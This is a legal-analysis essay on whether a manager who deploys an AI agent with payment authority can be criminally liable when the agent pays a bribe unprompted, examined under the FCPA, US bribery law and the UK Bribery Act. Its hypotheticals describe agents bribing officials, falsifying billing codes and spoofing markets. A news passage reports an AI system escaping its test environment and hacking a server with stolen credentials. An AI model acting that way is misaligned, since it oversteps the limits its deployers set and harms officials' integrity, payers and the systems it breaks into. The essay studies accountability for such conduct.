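# Locating corrupt intent in the human decision to deploy an AI agent with payment authority

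## When an AI agent pays a bribe and no person chose to

Bribery is a crime of intent. A payment that reaches an official, or someone close to one, is a bribe because of what the payer intends it to achieve, and prosecutors look for that intent in a person, such as the manager who ordered the payment or the broker who carried it. Companies have begun to let AI systems choose payees and send money without a human approving each transfer. If such a system pays a bribe that nobody ordered, it is not obvious who is guilty. One answer is to judge the people who decided to deploy the system by what they knew or risked when they made that decision.

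In a hypothetical case, an importer gives an AI agent a budget, the power to make about 5,000 payments a year and the objective of cutting import costs. Along with freight bills and storage fees, the agent pays $900 to a consultancy owned by a customs officer's brother. Customs then reclassifies the importer's goods under a heading with a lower duty. Nobody at the importer told the agent to pay the consultancy or knew that it had.

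An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal by acting through tools. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm's note for businesses, contrasts agents with chatbots, which answer a question and wait for the next one. An agent breaks its goal into steps and carries them out, sometimes for hours with nobody watching. The company that built the model is the developer. The importer, which put the agent to work, is the deployer. Its deployment decision is the whole set of human choices behind putting the agent to work: the agent's powers, its objective, its safeguards, and the approval to start it or keep it running.

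One of those powers is payment authority, the technical ability to send money without anyone approving each payment. Because the ability is technical, the importer's agent can pay the consultancy even if company policy forbids payments to officials' relatives. Company lawyers are already concerned about such agents. Mondaq's *Who Said 'Buy'?*, from October 2026, discusses companies whose agents pay invoices and move treasury funds, and warns that controls built around a human clicking "approve" may need to be redesigned. The importer's agent makes 5,000 payments a year, or about twenty every working day, and avoiding those approvals was much of the reason for using it.

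### Conduct and mental element

A criminal conviction ordinarily requires both a wrongful act or omission and a culpable state of mind at the time of the act. *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practitioners that Josh Geltzer and Jeff Habenicht of the law firm WilmerHale published in Just Security in January 2026, sets out this rule. Lawyers call the required state of mind mens rea, or the mental element.

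Bribery depends on intent more than most crimes do. A dead body is evidence of harm whatever anyone intended, but a $900 transfer to a consultancy is evidence of very little. If the consultancy gave honest advice on tariff headings, the payment was a business expense, though perhaps an unwise one given the brother's involvement. If its purpose was to get the officer to misuse his post, it was a bribe. Statutes word this differently, but nearly all of them require someone who had a purpose in mind.

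The usual American legal terms for states of mind come from the *Model Penal Code*, a model statute that the American Law Institute adopted in 1962 and many US states have drawn on. The code defines four levels, and the right-hand column below applies each to the manager at the importer who approved the deployment.

| Level | Test in the Code | The importer's manager |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The result is the person's conscious object | Wants the agent to buy favours from customs officers |
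| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | Wants no bribes, but is sure that the 5,000 payments will include one |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, a gross deviation from law-abiding conduct | Has seen the agent offer an official money in a test, and starts it anyway with no check on payees |
| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk and is not | Never thinks about bribery, though any reasonable manager would have |

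The example does not give enough detail to show which of these four the manager fits. The manager may fit none of them, if no reasonable person would have seen the risk.

Under the Code, a prosecutor has to prove the mental element separately for each material element of the offence. The manager might know that the agent pays consultancies but not that one of them belongs to an officer's brother. If an offence doesn't specify a state of mind, the Code requires at least recklessness, so negligence is enough only where the legislature has provided for it. This distinction matters for deployers because a manager who was aware of the risk and went ahead was reckless, while one who never saw it, however foolishly, was at most negligent.

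### The missing mind

A recent case shows the kind of evidence prosecutors normally have. The Scoular Company, a Nebraska agricultural business, will pay over $10 million to resolve a bribery investigation, according to the Justice Department's July 2026 press release, *Agricultural Company to Pay Over $10M to Resolve Foreign Bribery Case*. Between 2013 and 2019, customs brokers paid Mexican officials about $2,000 per train to let through shipments in which inspectors had found soil and other impurities. The brokers billed Scoular for the bribes as reinspection fees. Scoular employees directed the payments and messaged one another about them on WhatsApp.

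Without the employees' directions and the messages, the payments alone would make a case close to the importer's. Such a case presents the missing-mind problem, in which the conduct of a crime has occurred but no person had the required state of mind at the time.

Under current law, nobody can prosecute the software itself. Huq's *When Autonomous AI Breaks the Law* reports the view of the Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, that AI systems lack legal personality and so cannot be sued or prosecuted. The Model Penal Code extends the word "person" to corporations and associations, but no further. Some scholars have considered changing this. In Stanford HAI's *When Artificial Agents Lie, Defame, and Defraud, Who Is to Blame?* (2021), the linguist Christopher Potts and six co-authors listed bribery among the offences they expected people to accuse artificial agents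 of committing. They left open the possibility of penalties for the agent itself, modelled on those for a corporation or a dangerous animal.

Prosecuting the company tends to lead back to a person, because the rules for attributing a state of mind to a company, though they vary, usually start with someone who had it. Huq recounts the Law Commission's example of an AI system that makes false statements to investors without the knowledge of anyone who works for the company. If prosecutors cannot prove the knowledge or recklessness that the offence requires, the company may not be guilty. The Commission points out that the law leaves plenty of harm unpunished, and that a gap in the law is not by itself a reason to close it.

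The fullest statement of the problem comes from two lawyers at the firm Wiley Rein, one of whom defends companies against government enforcement. Their paper, *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* (Peterson and Nolette, 2025), bases its argument on two hypotheticals ("scienter" is the legal term for guilty knowledge). In one, a hospital in financial trouble deploys an agent to assign billing codes and send invoices to the federal government, with instructions to maximise receipts and avoid breaking the law. After some months the agent determines that the hospital will not survive without more income and begins to assign false codes that inflate what the government pays. A person who did this "knowingly and willfully" would be guilty of health care fraud and could face ten years in prison.

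In the other hypothetical, a small trading firm has an agent that trades when the human traders are away. The firm has programmed the agent to obey securities law, but doesn't know that the agent's material includes a version of the US Code from before 2010, when Congress expressly outlawed spoofing (placing bids or offers with the intent to cancel them before anyone can accept). The agent concludes that spoofing is legal and does a great deal of it.

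Peterson and Nolette conclude that no human acted "knowingly" or "willfully" in either case. At worst, they write, people were negligent in failing to catch the errors, and negligence is not enough under statutes of this kind. They doubt that courts could convict individuals vicariously, for acts they neither committed nor knew about, because due process generally requires some personal blame. The companies are also hard to convict, because corporate guilt "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees", in the words of a 2009 appeals court decision they quote. They suggest that legislatures could lower the mental state required for some crimes to negligence, or remove the requirement, and they expect prosecutors to turn to civil statutes in the meantime.

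This seems right about the facts they chose, but the conclusion depends heavily on those facts. Both companies told their agents to obey the law, and neither had any warning. The article doesn't mention what the hospital's managers saw in trials, or whether anyone looked at the codes during the months before the fraud began. If the finance director had watched the agent inflate codes in a pilot and approved it anyway, it would be odd to call negligence the worst that anyone could be accused of. The article also skips recklessness, the level between knowledge and negligence. This omission matters little for health care fraud and spoofing, because the statutes require at least knowledge, but it would matter more for any offence where recklessness is enough.

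Other writers find the gap less natural or less acceptable. Ayres and Balkin, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, warn that if liability depends on intention, the law might immunise the use of programs that have none. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that the impasse disappears once lawyers treat intent as a tool for allocating blame instead of a description of someone's state of mind.

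### What prosecutors have done so far

News searches in early December 2026 found no prosecution for a bribe paid by an autonomous AI agent, though an unannounced investigation could exist. The Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who’s legally responsible?* (2026) describes the closest real events, which are the hacking incidents of 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that one of its systems had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers, to get information it needed for a task. Anthropic, Meta and Google later made similar disclosures. As of late September, the FBI had announced no investigation.

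Former prosecutors and officials disagree about the companies' legal liability. Kiran Raj, once a senior Justice Department official, told the Associated Press, in a report carried by the Los Angeles Times, that even if an agent does something intentionally, it will be hard to attribute that intention to the company. Michael Zweiback, who used to run a federal cybercrime section in Los Angeles, thinks prosecutors have statutes they can use against a company that tests its agents recklessly. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, suggested to Congress that the bureau would pursue people who create models to commit crimes, which would exclude careless deployers. In August the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) noted that no court had yet addressed how to measure intent under the main federal hacking statute when an AI system does the hacking.

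MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill two senators announced in October 2026, would apply to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. The operator must knowingly run the agent, but the recklessness is in what the agent then does. This neatly avoids the need to show that a person chose the harmful act, but the bill covers only hacking and would not apply to the $900 payment.

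### The argument from deployment

Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, told the Associated Press, in the same Los Angeles Times article, that accountability for the hacks will depend on what companies knew when they were developing the models, what they understood could happen and what guardrails they had. He compared them, with some hesitation, to the owner of a tiger who leaves the cage unlocked. Applied to bribery and to deployers, the thought becomes an argument with three premises:

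1. A person chose to deploy the agent, with these powers and this objective.
2. That person made the choice in some state of mind about the possibility that the agent would pay a bribe.
3. That state of mind can satisfy the mental element of an offence.

If all three conditions hold, a person had corrupt intent when they decided to launch the agent. Investigators should have looked for it then, rather than on the day of the payment.

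The first premise is hardly in doubt factually, since somebody at the importer connected the agent to the company's bank account and approved the start. The Model Penal Code gives another reason to look at that decision. It bases guilt on conduct that includes a voluntary act and defines an act as a bodily movement, and no person made a bodily movement to send the $900. But the launch may have come months before the payment, and criminal law ordinarily requires the guilty mind and the guilty conduct to coincide. The premise helps a prosecutor only if fault at deployment can count for a payment that the agent makes later.

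The second premise is about evidence. Managers seldom write down that they expect bribes, so a prosecutor would have to infer the manager's state of mind from the breadth of the agent's spending powers, the wording of its objective and the test results that the manager read or ignored. An objective such as "Cut import costs" proves little on its own, since every importer wants that. The premise does not help a prosecutor when nobody could have foreseen the payment, because a manager who had no thought of bribery, and no reason to think of it, had no guilty state of mind.

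The third premise looks the most open to challenge. Prosecutors have brought charges over decisions made before the harm occurred, and Geltzer and Habenicht collect examples. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people, alleging that executives had known of the design flaw and put cost savings first. The jury acquitted. When a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the car company but charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device. A California jury convicted Marjorie Knoller, whose dogs killed a neighbour after about 30 earlier incidents and repeated warnings. Geltzer and Habenicht conclude from these cases that the outcome depends heavily on how predictable the specific harm was and how the defendant responded to warning signs.

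But these cases all involved deaths, and homicide law has offences for people who knowingly risk someone else's life. A manager who runs the risk of a bribe may have been as careless of the law as Knoller was of her neighbours and still not have committed an offence that requires a corrupt purpose. Whether the manager's state of mind is enough depends on the wording of the bribery statute charged.

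## What bribery offences require of the payer's mind

The law that covers the importer's $900 payment depends on where the importer does business and which government employs the customs officer. If the importer is American and the officer works for another country, the main offence is in the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) of 1977. If the officer works for the United States, prosecutors would use section 201 of Title 18, the federal law on bribing American officials. The UK's Bribery Act 2010 can apply to an importer with business in the UK, wherever the officer works. The statutes differ in which acts they cover and how bad the payer's motive must be.

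### "Corruptly" under the FCPA

The FCPA has parallel provisions for public companies and for other American businesses. The provision for other businesses, in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, applies to the business and its officers, directors, employees and agents. They may not use the mail or any channel of interstate commerce "corruptly in furtherance of" an offer, a payment, a promise to pay or an authorization of payment. The money must be for a foreign official or someone who will pass it on to one. Its purpose must be to influence the official's decisions, induce a breach of duty or secure an improper advantage, in order to help the company win or keep business.

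A prosecutor would have little trouble proving several of these elements. A wire transfer through an American bank is interstate commerce. The Act has no minimum amount, so $900 is legally enough. However, *A Resource Guide to the U.S. Foreign Corrupt Practices Act*, from the U.S. Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission, notes that the two agencies have pursued small payments only as part of a systemic or long-standing scheme. It makes little difference that the money went to the officer's brother. The guide describes a defendant who was sentenced to prison after paying bills and buying airline tickets for a cousin and close friend of an official.

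"Corruptly" is much harder. The guide adopts Congress's 1977 explanation that the payer must intend to induce the recipient to misuse an official position. The bribe need not succeed. In one of the guide's cases, a New York property broker promised a $2.5 million bribe to an official at a Middle Eastern sovereign wealth fund and gave a middleman $500,000 of it in advance. The middleman had no connection with the official and kept the money. The broker was still guilty because he had intended the money to bribe the official.

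The same rule helps the importer's manager. Customs reclassified the goods, and the officer may well have done it because of the $900, but a bribe's success adds no evidence of what the manager intended. The prosecutor still has to show that somebody at the importer wanted an officer to misuse his post.

### Lower customs duty as a business advantage

An American appeals court has dealt with customs bribes much like the importer's, except that people arranged them. David Kay and Douglas Murphy were executives of American Rice, a Houston company that exported rice to Haiti in the 1990s. According to the indictment, which Wiener summarised in *U.S. v. Kay* (2004), they bribed customs officials to accept shipping documents that left out a third of the rice, and calculated the bribes as a percentage of the value of the unreported rice. The trial judge dismissed the charges, ruling that saving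 duty is not the same as obtaining or retaining business. The appeals court reversed him, holding that such bribes "could (but do not necessarily)" come under the Act, and that prosecutors had to show that the defendants meant the savings to help the company get or keep business.

A jury then convicted both men, and the court upheld the convictions in *United States of America v. David Kay; Douglas Murphy* (2007). Trial testimony indicated that American Rice thought it needed the payments to compete with importers who paid lower taxes or none.

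This business element decided two appeals in *Kay*, but it is probably the easiest one for a prosecutor to prove against a deployer. A manager who tells an agent to cut import costs wants lower duties, presumably because cheaper imports help the company compete. The manager had that aim at launch and may even have written it down, but the aim itself is not corrupt.

The prosecutor must also prove that the defendant acted corruptly. The trial judge in *Kay* told the jury that a corrupt act is a voluntary and intentional one, done with "a bad purpose or evil motive" of achieving an unlawful result, or of achieving a lawful result by unlawful means. Bribery to cut costs could fit the second description, because cutting costs is lawful, but only if the unlawful means were part of the defendant's purpose. Kay and Murphy had chosen their means, down to the percentages. The importer's manager chose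 only the goal of cutting costs, and the agent found bribery as a way to achieve it.

Another passage in the 2007 opinion concerns risks about the law, so it does not cover careless deployers, though prosecutors may be tempted to read it as a rule about recklessness. Quoting an older Supreme Court case, Higginbotham wrote that a person who deliberately goes very close to forbidden conduct "shall take the risk that he may cross the line". The court was answering a complaint that the FCPA had been too unclear to give fair warning. Kay and Murphy knew exactly what they were paying for and took a risk about the law. A manager who launches an agent without payee checks takes a risk about the facts, because he doesn't know whether there will be a bribe at all.

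The FCPA also exempts payments that speed up or secure routine official action, such as processing papers. A payment for a false classification would not qualify for this exemption, but if the importer's goods did belong under the lower heading, a defence lawyer could argue that the agent paid only to get the paperwork done.

Individuals face up to five years in prison, but only if they also violated the Act "willfully". The Higginbotham opinion sets out three meanings that courts have given this word. The most lenient requires only that defendants know what they are doing, the intermediate one that they also know it is somehow unlawful, and the strictest that they know which statute they are breaking. The court rejected the strictest meaning for the FCPA. Since almost any manager who intends to bribe a customs officer knows that it is wrong, wilfulness adds little to "corruptly" in practice.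 A company can be guilty without wilfulness and fined up to $2 million, but the prosecutor must still prove corrupt intent.

### Whether spending powers are an "authorization"

Nobody at the importer offered or sent anything to the brother. But the FCPA also covers authorising a payment, and the manager authorised the agent to make payments. If granting general spending powers counts as authorising a payment, the decision to deploy the agent is the criminal act, and the prosecutor does not need to explain how a transfer by software can be the act of a person.

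The best support for this reading is a hypothetical in the U.S. Department of Justice guide, in which an executive authorises others to pay "whoever you need to" in a foreign government to obtain a contract. According to the guide, the executive has violated the Act even if nobody ever offers or pays a bribe. Like the importer's manager, the executive doesn't know who will receive the money, how much, or when. It should make no difference if the instruction goes to an AI agent instead of an employee. On the guide's reasoning, the offence would be complete once the executive sent the instruction, before the agent paid anyone.

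The hypothetical works, though, because the executive's instruction is about people in a foreign government and a contract they control. Without those details, "pay whoever you need to" is something a manager might say to the clerk who books the lorries. The Act's wording supports this distinction, since it prohibits authorising a payment *to a foreign official* for one of the listed purposes. A manager can authorise thousands of payments to suppliers without authorising one of that kind.

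Much of the argument's appeal comes from using "authority" in two senses. Payment authority is the technical ability to make payments, which the agent keeps even if the importer has forbidden payments to officials' relatives. Authorization under the FCPA depends on what a person has approved. For example, a company that gives an employee a credit card with no limit has not authorized whatever the employee steals with it.

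General spending powers alone therefore probably do not authorize the $900, although no court has yet decided the point for an AI agent. The argument for authorization is much stronger if the manager approved something narrower. An instruction to pay "whoever can get us the lower heading" comes close to the guide's hypothetical. So does leaving the agent running after the manager has seen and understood the payment to the consultancy, because the manager is then approving further payments of a known kind.

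### Software as the person in the middle

Bribes often pass through consultants, so the FCPA covers a payment to "any person, while knowing" that some of the money will go to an official. This wording would help a prosecutor, because the Act defines "knowing" to include awareness of a high probability. If the AI agent counted as "any person", the manager would have given money to an intermediary that was likely to bribe someone with it.

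This has two difficulties. The FCPA provision defines "knowing" but not "person", and in federal statutes that word normally means human beings and organisations such as companies, not software. More basically, the manager never paid the agent anything. Its budget only limits how much of the importer's money it can send, and the $900 stayed in the importer's account until it went to the consultancy.

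A manager who lets an AI agent hire customs consultants, knowing that some of them will share their fees with customs officers, fits the statute's words on payments through an intermediary. The consultancy is the intermediary, so the prosecutor needs no theory about the status of software. The prosecutor would also have to prove that the manager acted corruptly, because that word applies to the whole prohibition, but a manager who knew where the fees were going would struggle to give an innocent reason for paying them.

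A manager who wants an AI agent to bribe officers has no defence in the fact that software is not a person. The agent's transfers are the company's own payments, as they would be if an employee had made them through online banking. The FCPA's penalties apply to businesses and to any "natural person" who is an officer, director, employee or agent of one. An "agent" who can be imprisoned under the statute is therefore a human being, and the penalties do not apply to the AI agent itself.

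### Bribing an American official

If the officer works for US customs, section 201 of the U.S. Code, *Bribery of public officials and witnesses*, applies. It covers anyone who "directly or indirectly, corruptly gives, offers or promises" something of value to a public official with intent to influence an official act. The maximum sentence is fifteen years. An official act includes a decision on any matter that may come before the official, which covers a tariff classification.

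This list of acts does not include authorization. A prosecutor therefore could not treat the manager's launch of the agent as a prohibited act in itself, which the FCPA might allow, and would have to show that the agent's giving or offering counts as the manager's.

The brother also matters more than he did under the FCPA. Section 201 covers what a payer gives the official, directly or indirectly, and an offer or promise *to the official* to pay somebody else. A transfer to a relative's firm that nobody mentions to the official is not obviously either. The prosecutor would need evidence that the officer benefited from the $900 or had received an offer. The agent's messages could supply that evidence if, for instance, the agent had written to the officer proposing to hire his brother.

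*Particular Elements*, an archived U.S. Department of Justice manual for federal prosecutors, defines "corruptly" as "with a bad or evil purpose". It separates this from the intent to influence, which concerns what the briber expects to get. The payer must also give, or mean to give, one thing in exchange for another (a quid pro quo). A manager who has never heard of the officer or the payment has no exchange in mind and would meet none of these requirements.

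Section 201 also contains a lesser offence, the illegal gratuity, with a maximum sentence of two years. The payer gives something to an official "for or because of" an official act, and the word "corruptly" does not appear. According to the manual, the defendant need only have acted knowingly and purposefully, not by mistake. This would cover a manager who knows that the agent sends presents to officers after favourable rulings and is happy for it to continue, even if no officer agreed to anything in return. It would not cover the manager in the original example, who knows nothing of the presents and so has not knowingly given them.

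### Intent in the UK Bribery Act

The law firm White & Case (2025) lists four principal offences in the Bribery Act: bribing another person (section 1), being bribed (section 2), bribing a foreign public official (section 6) and a commercial organisation's failure to prevent bribery (section 7). Only sections 1 and 6 require a particular state of mind in the payer.

A payer commits the section 1 offence by offering, promising or giving an advantage, intending it to induce someone to perform a function improperly or to reward them for having done so. It is also enough if the payer knows or believes that accepting the advantage would itself be improper. Under section 6, the payer must intend both to influence a foreign official in that capacity and to obtain or retain business or an advantage in the conduct of business. Section 6 does not require improper performance.

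Neither section uses the word "corruptly", so a prosecutor does not have to prove an evil motive. This could matter where bribing customs officers is normal, as it was in Haiti when American Rice traded there. A manager who regarded such payments as a harmless local custom could still have intended to influence the officer, which is all that section 6 requires on that point. Wanting lower duties does not amount to that intention unless the manager meant to get them by influencing officers.

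Under section 6, a payment to someone other than the official, such as the brother, counts only if the official requested it, assented to it or acquiesced in it, so the prosecutor would have to show that the officer knew about the $900. Section 1 is more flexible because the person who receives the advantage need not be the person who misuses a position.

If prosecutors charge the importer itself under these sections, courts still look to a person's intentions and attribute them to the company. Chambers' *Anti-Corruption 2026*, a guide for practitioners, calls this the "identification principle".

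### Failure to prevent bribery

Section 7 of the *Bribery Act 2010* seems to avoid this problem. A commercial organisation is guilty if a person associated with it bribes someone, intending to obtain or retain business, or a business advantage, for the organisation. The prosecutor need not prove that anyone senior knew about the bribe, or even that anyone was careless. The organisation has a defence if it proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent such bribery.

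As Korotana recounts in *The Corporate ‘Failure to Prevent’ Principle in the UK Bribery Act 2010* (2024), the draft bill of 2009 would have made a company liable only if a "responsible person" there had been negligent in failing to prevent the bribe. That requirement would have suited the argument from deployment, since a manager who launched a payment agent without any checks on payees could well be negligent. Parliament dropped it, which made the offence much easier to prove in ordinary cases. But the company's liability without fault still depends on somebody else having committed a crime, and when an AI agent makes the payment, it is not clear that anyone has.

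One of two reasons an AI agent may fall outside section 7 is that it is not a person. Section 8 defines an associated person as "a person who performs services" for or on behalf of the organisation, and gives employees, agents and subsidiaries as examples. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025) describes offences of this type as committed by an associated *natural* person. That is too narrow, because a subsidiary is a company, but software is neither a natural person nor a company. Calling a program an agent does not make it one under section 8, where the word means someone who acts for another in law.

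The other reason is that the associated person must have committed a crime. Under section 7, someone bribes "if, and only if" they are, or would be, guilty of an offence under section 1 or 6, and both sections require intention. A court willing to call the importer's agent a person would still have to find that it intended, in the criminal law's sense, to influence the officer, and that it was capable of guilt.

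The best opposing argument starts from the breadth of section 8. The capacity in which someone performs services does not matter, and a court must look at all the relevant circumstances, not just the legal relationship. The importer's agent performs services in every practical sense, because it finds, deals with and pays suppliers as a human purchasing agent would. The words "would be guilty" might then allow a court to consider whether a human who made the same payment, for the reasons recorded in the agent's logs, would have committed bribery. If so, the company would have to prove that it had adequate procedures.

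There is a good case for this as policy. Korotana argues that liability under section 7 attaches to the company directly, not vicariously, and that the legislation is meant to eliminate a corporate culture of bribery. If the wrong is the company's own failure, it is odd for the company to escape liability by replacing its purchasing agents with software that does the same thing. The defence of adequate procedures would protect a company that had tested and restricted its agent properly.

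This reading of the Act seems unlikely to succeed, because the hypothetical words have a narrower purpose. Under the Act, it does not matter whether the associated person has been prosecuted, and a court can ignore certain limits on where sections 1 and 6 apply. These provisions cover bribery that British prosecutors have not charged or could not charge. They do not supply a guilty mind where there was none, and an English court would hesitate to stretch the word "person" to create criminal liability. Parliament could add AI systems to section 8 in a sentence or two, but it would also have to decide what "guilty" means for them.

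Prosecutors may do better to treat the manager as the associated person, because the manager is an employee and section 8 presumes that employees perform services for the company. If the manager launched the agent intending it to influence officers, and the law treats the resulting bribe as the manager's, the company is liable under section 7 even if the manager was not senior enough to represent it. The case against the company then depends on what the manager intended at deployment.

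If the officer's brother really advised the importer on tariff headings through his consultancy, the consultancy performed services for the importer and may be an associated person. Suppose he then gave part of his $900 to the officer to secure the lower duty for his client. A human being would have the intention that section 1 or 6 requires, and the importer would be guilty unless it could prove adequate procedures, regardless of any intent on the part of the agent or the manager. The importer would not be liable on this basis if the consultancy only collected the money, because section 8 requires the court to disregard the bribe when deciding whether someone performs services.

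The parallel offence of failure to prevent fraud, which now covers large organisations, has produced more discussion of AI. WilmerHale's *How AI use can increase failure to prevent fraud risk* (2026) describes a finance director who approves an AI-drafted announcement that a contract is already profitable, knowing that nobody has signed the contract. The firm locates the guilty mind in the director at the moment of approval, and considers it largely irrelevant that the error began with the AI system. This resembles the argument from deployment, but the director's case is easier than the importer's for two reasons. First, the director read the false statement, whereas no one at the importer saw the payment. Second, fraud by false representation covers people who know that a statement *might* be misleading, provided they are also dishonest and intend a gain or loss, whereas knowing that an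 agent might pay a bribe does not satisfy section 1 or 6.

WilmerHale also points out that prosecutors must prove the associated person's crime to the criminal standard, but that companies negotiating settlements have tended to accept that the underlying bribe occurred. A company whose AI agent had paid a bribe might do the same to end an investigation quickly. The first British case on an AI agent's bribe could then be a settlement in which nobody tests whether software can be an associated person.

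The table sets out what each offence would require of the deployer. Recklessness is not enough for any of them, though it would be under some proposals for reform. The offences also differ from the law in countries that count dolus eventualis, the acceptance of a possible result, as intent.

| Offence | Mental state required | Could fault at deployment meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| FCPA: authorising a payment to a foreign official | Corrupt purpose; also wilfulness, to punish an individual | Yes, if the deployer meant officials to be paid; general spending powers alone are probably not enough |
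| FCPA: payment through another person | Corrupt purpose, and knowledge that money will reach an official | Yes, if the deployer knew that payees would pass money on and acted corruptly |
| Section 201: bribery | Corrupt purpose, and intent to influence an official act | Only with that purpose, and if the agent's payment counts as the deployer's |
| Section 201: gratuity | Knowing and purposeful giving, for or because of an official act | Possibly, if the deployer knew that the agent rewarded officials |
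| Bribery Act, section 1 | Intent to induce or reward improper performance, or knowledge or belief that acceptance would be improper | Only if the deployer had one of these states of mind about the agent's payments |
| Bribery Act, section 6 | Intent to influence a foreign official and to gain business or a business advantage | Only if the deployer meant the agent to influence officials |
| Bribery Act, section 7 | None in the company, but an associated person must be guilty under section 1 or 6 | Not by carelessness alone, though careless deployment can defeat the "adequate procedures" defence |

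## Whether fault at deployment can count for a later payment

Suppose the importer's manager did want customs officers bribed when he approved the agent in March, and the agent paid the consultancy in September. By then the manager had moved on to other work and was no longer thinking about customs. The guilty mind and the guilty act are supposed to coincide, but here they are six months apart. Courts and legislatures dealt with such gaps long before software existed, in cases about poison, luggage and guns wired to doors. Their solutions work well against this manager, but much less well against one who never wanted a bribe.

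### Coincidence of act and mind

Under California's Penal Code, every crime requires a "union, or joint operation of act and intent, or criminal negligence". This rule stops courts from combining a bad intention with an unconnected accident to make a crime. A man who plans to shoot his uncle on Friday but accidentally kills him in a car crash on Thursday is not a murderer. He intended a death and caused one, but he was not carrying out his plan when he drove.

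Under the rule, the defendant's state of mind must coincide with the defendant's own conduct, but the harm can come later. Someone who posts a poisoned cake commits murder even if he is asleep when the victim eats it. In *R v Jakeman*, a case from the early 1980s, the English Court of Appeal applied the same reasoning to a change of heart. A woman had checked in suitcases of cannabis at Accra, bound for London. She said she gave up the plan on the way and abandoned the bags in Paris, but officials there sent them on. The court upheld her conviction because the relevant state of mind was the one she had when she sent the bags off.

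For a deployer, the equivalent moment is the launch. If the manager approved the agent in March intending it to bribe officers, his act and his intention coincided then. Under the reasoning in *Jakeman*, he would probably be guilty even if he changed his mind in April but did nothing to stop the agent.

The prosecutor must still show that the manager committed a prohibited act. In murder, that act is causing a death, which the poisoner did. But bribery statutes mostly list specific acts, such as giving, offering and promising, and the agent sent the money. Unless the launch is itself a prohibited act, as it might be under the FCPA if it counts as an authorization, the prosecutor needs a rule that attributes the agent's payment to the manager.

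### The innocent agent

The oldest such rule is the doctrine of innocent agency. Courts treat a person who gets somebody blameless to carry out a crime as having committed it directly. In *R v Michael*, an English case of 1840, a mother gave a nurse a bottle of laudanum for her baby and said it was medicine. The nurse decided the baby didn't need any and left the bottle on a mantelpiece, where her own five-year-old son found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The judges held that this counted as the mother administering the poison herself.

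The federal version, section 2(b) of Title 18, punishes as a principal anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be an offence "if directly performed by him or another".

It probably makes little difference that the importer's agent is software. The Model Penal Code's version would leave software out, because it covers causing "an innocent or irresponsible person" to act, but section 2(b) is less specific, and the official note to the 1948 revision of the federal code refers to an "innocent agent or instrumentality". People have also always been responsible for what they do with tools.

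Section 2(b) could therefore fill the gap in section 201, which does not cover authorising a bribe, by treating the agent's payment as the manager's. It transfers only the act, so the manager must have had the corrupt purpose himself. The words "if directly performed by him" also suggest a test, which is whether the payment would be a bribe if the manager had sent the $900 himself with the aims and beliefs he had at launch. It would be a bribe if he wanted a customs officer to misuse his post, but a business expense if he only wanted cheaper imports and knew of no connection between the consultancy and the officer.

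Prosecutors might cite *Pereira v. United States* (1954) to soften this requirement, but they would still have to show that the manager intended a bribe. In that case, about a man who swindled a wealthy widow, the Supreme Court held that a person "causes" the use of the mails, as mail fraud requires, even if he only could have foreseen that someone would post a letter. An agent's bribes may be foreseeable in the same way. But the letter only brought the fraud under federal law, and Pereira had intended the fraud from the start. By analogy, a manager who intended a bribe need not have intended that the money would travel by wire.

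*Michael* is a better guide to what a deployer can leave to chance. The laudanum reached the baby in a way the mother had never imagined, through a child she had not asked to do anything, but this was no defence because she had meant the baby to die of it. Likewise, a manager who wants officers bribed has no defence in leaving the agent to choose the consultancy, the amount and the month, because those choices affect only how the bribe is paid.

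### Devices set to act alone

The law on traps is relevant to software that runs unattended because a trap cannot notice that something is wrong and stop, as a human go-between might. The Supreme Court of California considered a trap in *People v. Ceballos* (1974). In May 1970, after someone tried to force his garage doors, Don Ceballos mounted a loaded .22 pistol inside the garage and wired it to fire when one of the doors opened a few inches. Two days later, while he was out, a sixteen-year-old boy removed the lock with a crowbar and pulled the door, and the bullet hit him in the face. A jury convicted Ceballos of assault with a deadly weapon.

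California defines assault as an unlawful attempt to injure someone, coupled with a "present ability" to do it. That requirement might seem to favour a defendant who was somewhere else, but the opinion does not discuss it. Ceballos argued instead that he could lawfully have shot the boy if he had been at home, and was therefore entitled to use a wire to do the same in his absence. The Supreme Court of California unanimously rejected this argument. It reasoned that a person on the spot may realise that there is no need to shoot, while deadly devices are "without mercy or discretion". It also refused to adopt a rule under which guilt would depend on who happened to open the door.

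*Ceballos* is therefore weaker authority on the timing of intent than its facts suggest, but the court's answer to one of the lesser arguments does bear on it. Ceballos also relied on the right to use force when arresting a felon. To decide whether arrest had been his "intent in shooting", the court looked at why he said he had set the trap. He had wanted to keep burglars out and protect his belongings, and had shown no intention of arresting anybody, so the defence failed. The court evidently treated his purpose in wiring the pistol as his purpose when it fired. It would not credit him with a further purpose he had not had, and a prosecutor should not be able to add a further purpose either.

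Ceballos did not know who would open the door, or when. Likewise, a manager who sets an agent to bribe customs officers does not need to know which officers it will find. But the pistol could only shoot whoever came in, and Ceballos had chosen that outcome. The manager who told the importer's agent to cut costs had not chosen how it would do so. The agent could have bargained over freight rates, challenged the tariff heading through the proper procedure or paid the officer's brother.

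### Prior fault

Sometimes a person lacks a guilty mind at the time of the harm because of something he did earlier. Lawyers in civil-law countries discuss such cases as *actio libera in causa*, an act that is free in its cause. For example, a man who attacks someone while senselessly drunk is not in control when he strikes, but he was when he started drinking. In *People v. Decina* (1956), a standard American example, a driver who knew he was subject to epileptic seizures had one at the wheel, and his car killed four children. New York's highest court held that prosecutors could charge him, although he had lost control by then, because he had chosen to drive knowing the danger.

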